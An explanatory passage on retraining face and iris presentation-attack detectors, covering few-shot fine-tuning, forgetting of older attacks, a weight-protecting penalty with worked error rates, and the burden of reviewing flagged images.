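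The number of images a developer needs depends on how much the artifacts vary and on what the network has already learned. After fine-tuning on 50 images, D-NetPAD caught all the other film-covered eyes, but its BPCER afterwards is unknown. *Universal Material Translator* (2019) transfers the look of a new fingerprint material from a few images to many genuine prints, much like the synthetic method above. *Learning Meta Model for Zero- and Few-shot Face Anti-spoofing* (2019) trains the face detector from the start to learn from a few examples.

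Retraining can also make a detector forget older attacks, because it changes weights the detector uses to recognise them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on printed faces from one collection and then on screen replays from another (*Steering Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Incremental Face Presentation Attack Detection*). After ordinary fine-tuning, its half total error rate was 0.13% on the new replays but 14.18% on the old prints. Training on both collections together gave 0.17% on the replays and 0.07% on the prints. This rate averages accepted attacks and rejected living people, so it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned detector had begun to accept prints or reject living people.

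The simplest remedy is to keep the old images and train on everything again. Face and iris images are personal data, however, and *Rehearsal-Free Domain Continual Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) points out that storing them raises privacy problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues instead penalised changes to important weights:

L = L_new + ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the error on the new images, θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after the earlier training, and F_i measures how much the old task depends on that weight. Changing a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the penalty if F_i is 10, but only 0.002 if F_i is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new attack mainly by changing weights that mattered little to the old task. The researchers applied the penalty to the half of the weights that mattered most for each earlier collection, and gave each collection its own small set of trainable inputs.

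This method had an error of 0.84% on the old prints and 0.17% on the new replays. Each update used 100 batches of eight images, so at most 800 images. In a longer sequence of four collections, protecting old knowledge slightly raised the error on the newest collection, to 2.59% compared with 0% for ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments covered prints and replays from different collections, and none involved a known artifact with new optical properties.

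Retraining a detector on a new attack usually requires someone to notice the attack first. *Detection and Continual Learning of Novel Face Presentation Attacks* (2021) proposes finding new attacks automatically by flagging images that lie far from the training data, then retraining on those images and stored older ones. But an artifact that the detector accepts as an ordinary genuine face never enters the retraining set.

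Flagged images also need checking. If 10,000 genuine users and ten people with textured lenses passed through a gate that used Diff-IrisPAD, the detector would flag about 1,119 genuine users and two of the lens wearers. A reviewer would have to find those two among more than 1,100 images. Mislabelling the rest as attacks would train the detector to reject genuine users.

Retraining on one optical change may also leave the detector vulnerable to another. In the earlier toy case, the glare-heavy rule accepted an artifact without glare. Suppose retraining on that artifact produced the rule 0.8 × texture + 0.2 × glare, which would score the artifact 0.66 and reject it. If an attacker then kept the glare at 0.9 and smoothed the texture to 0.2, the new rule would score this version 0.34 and accept it. The old rule would have scored it 0.76 and rejected it.
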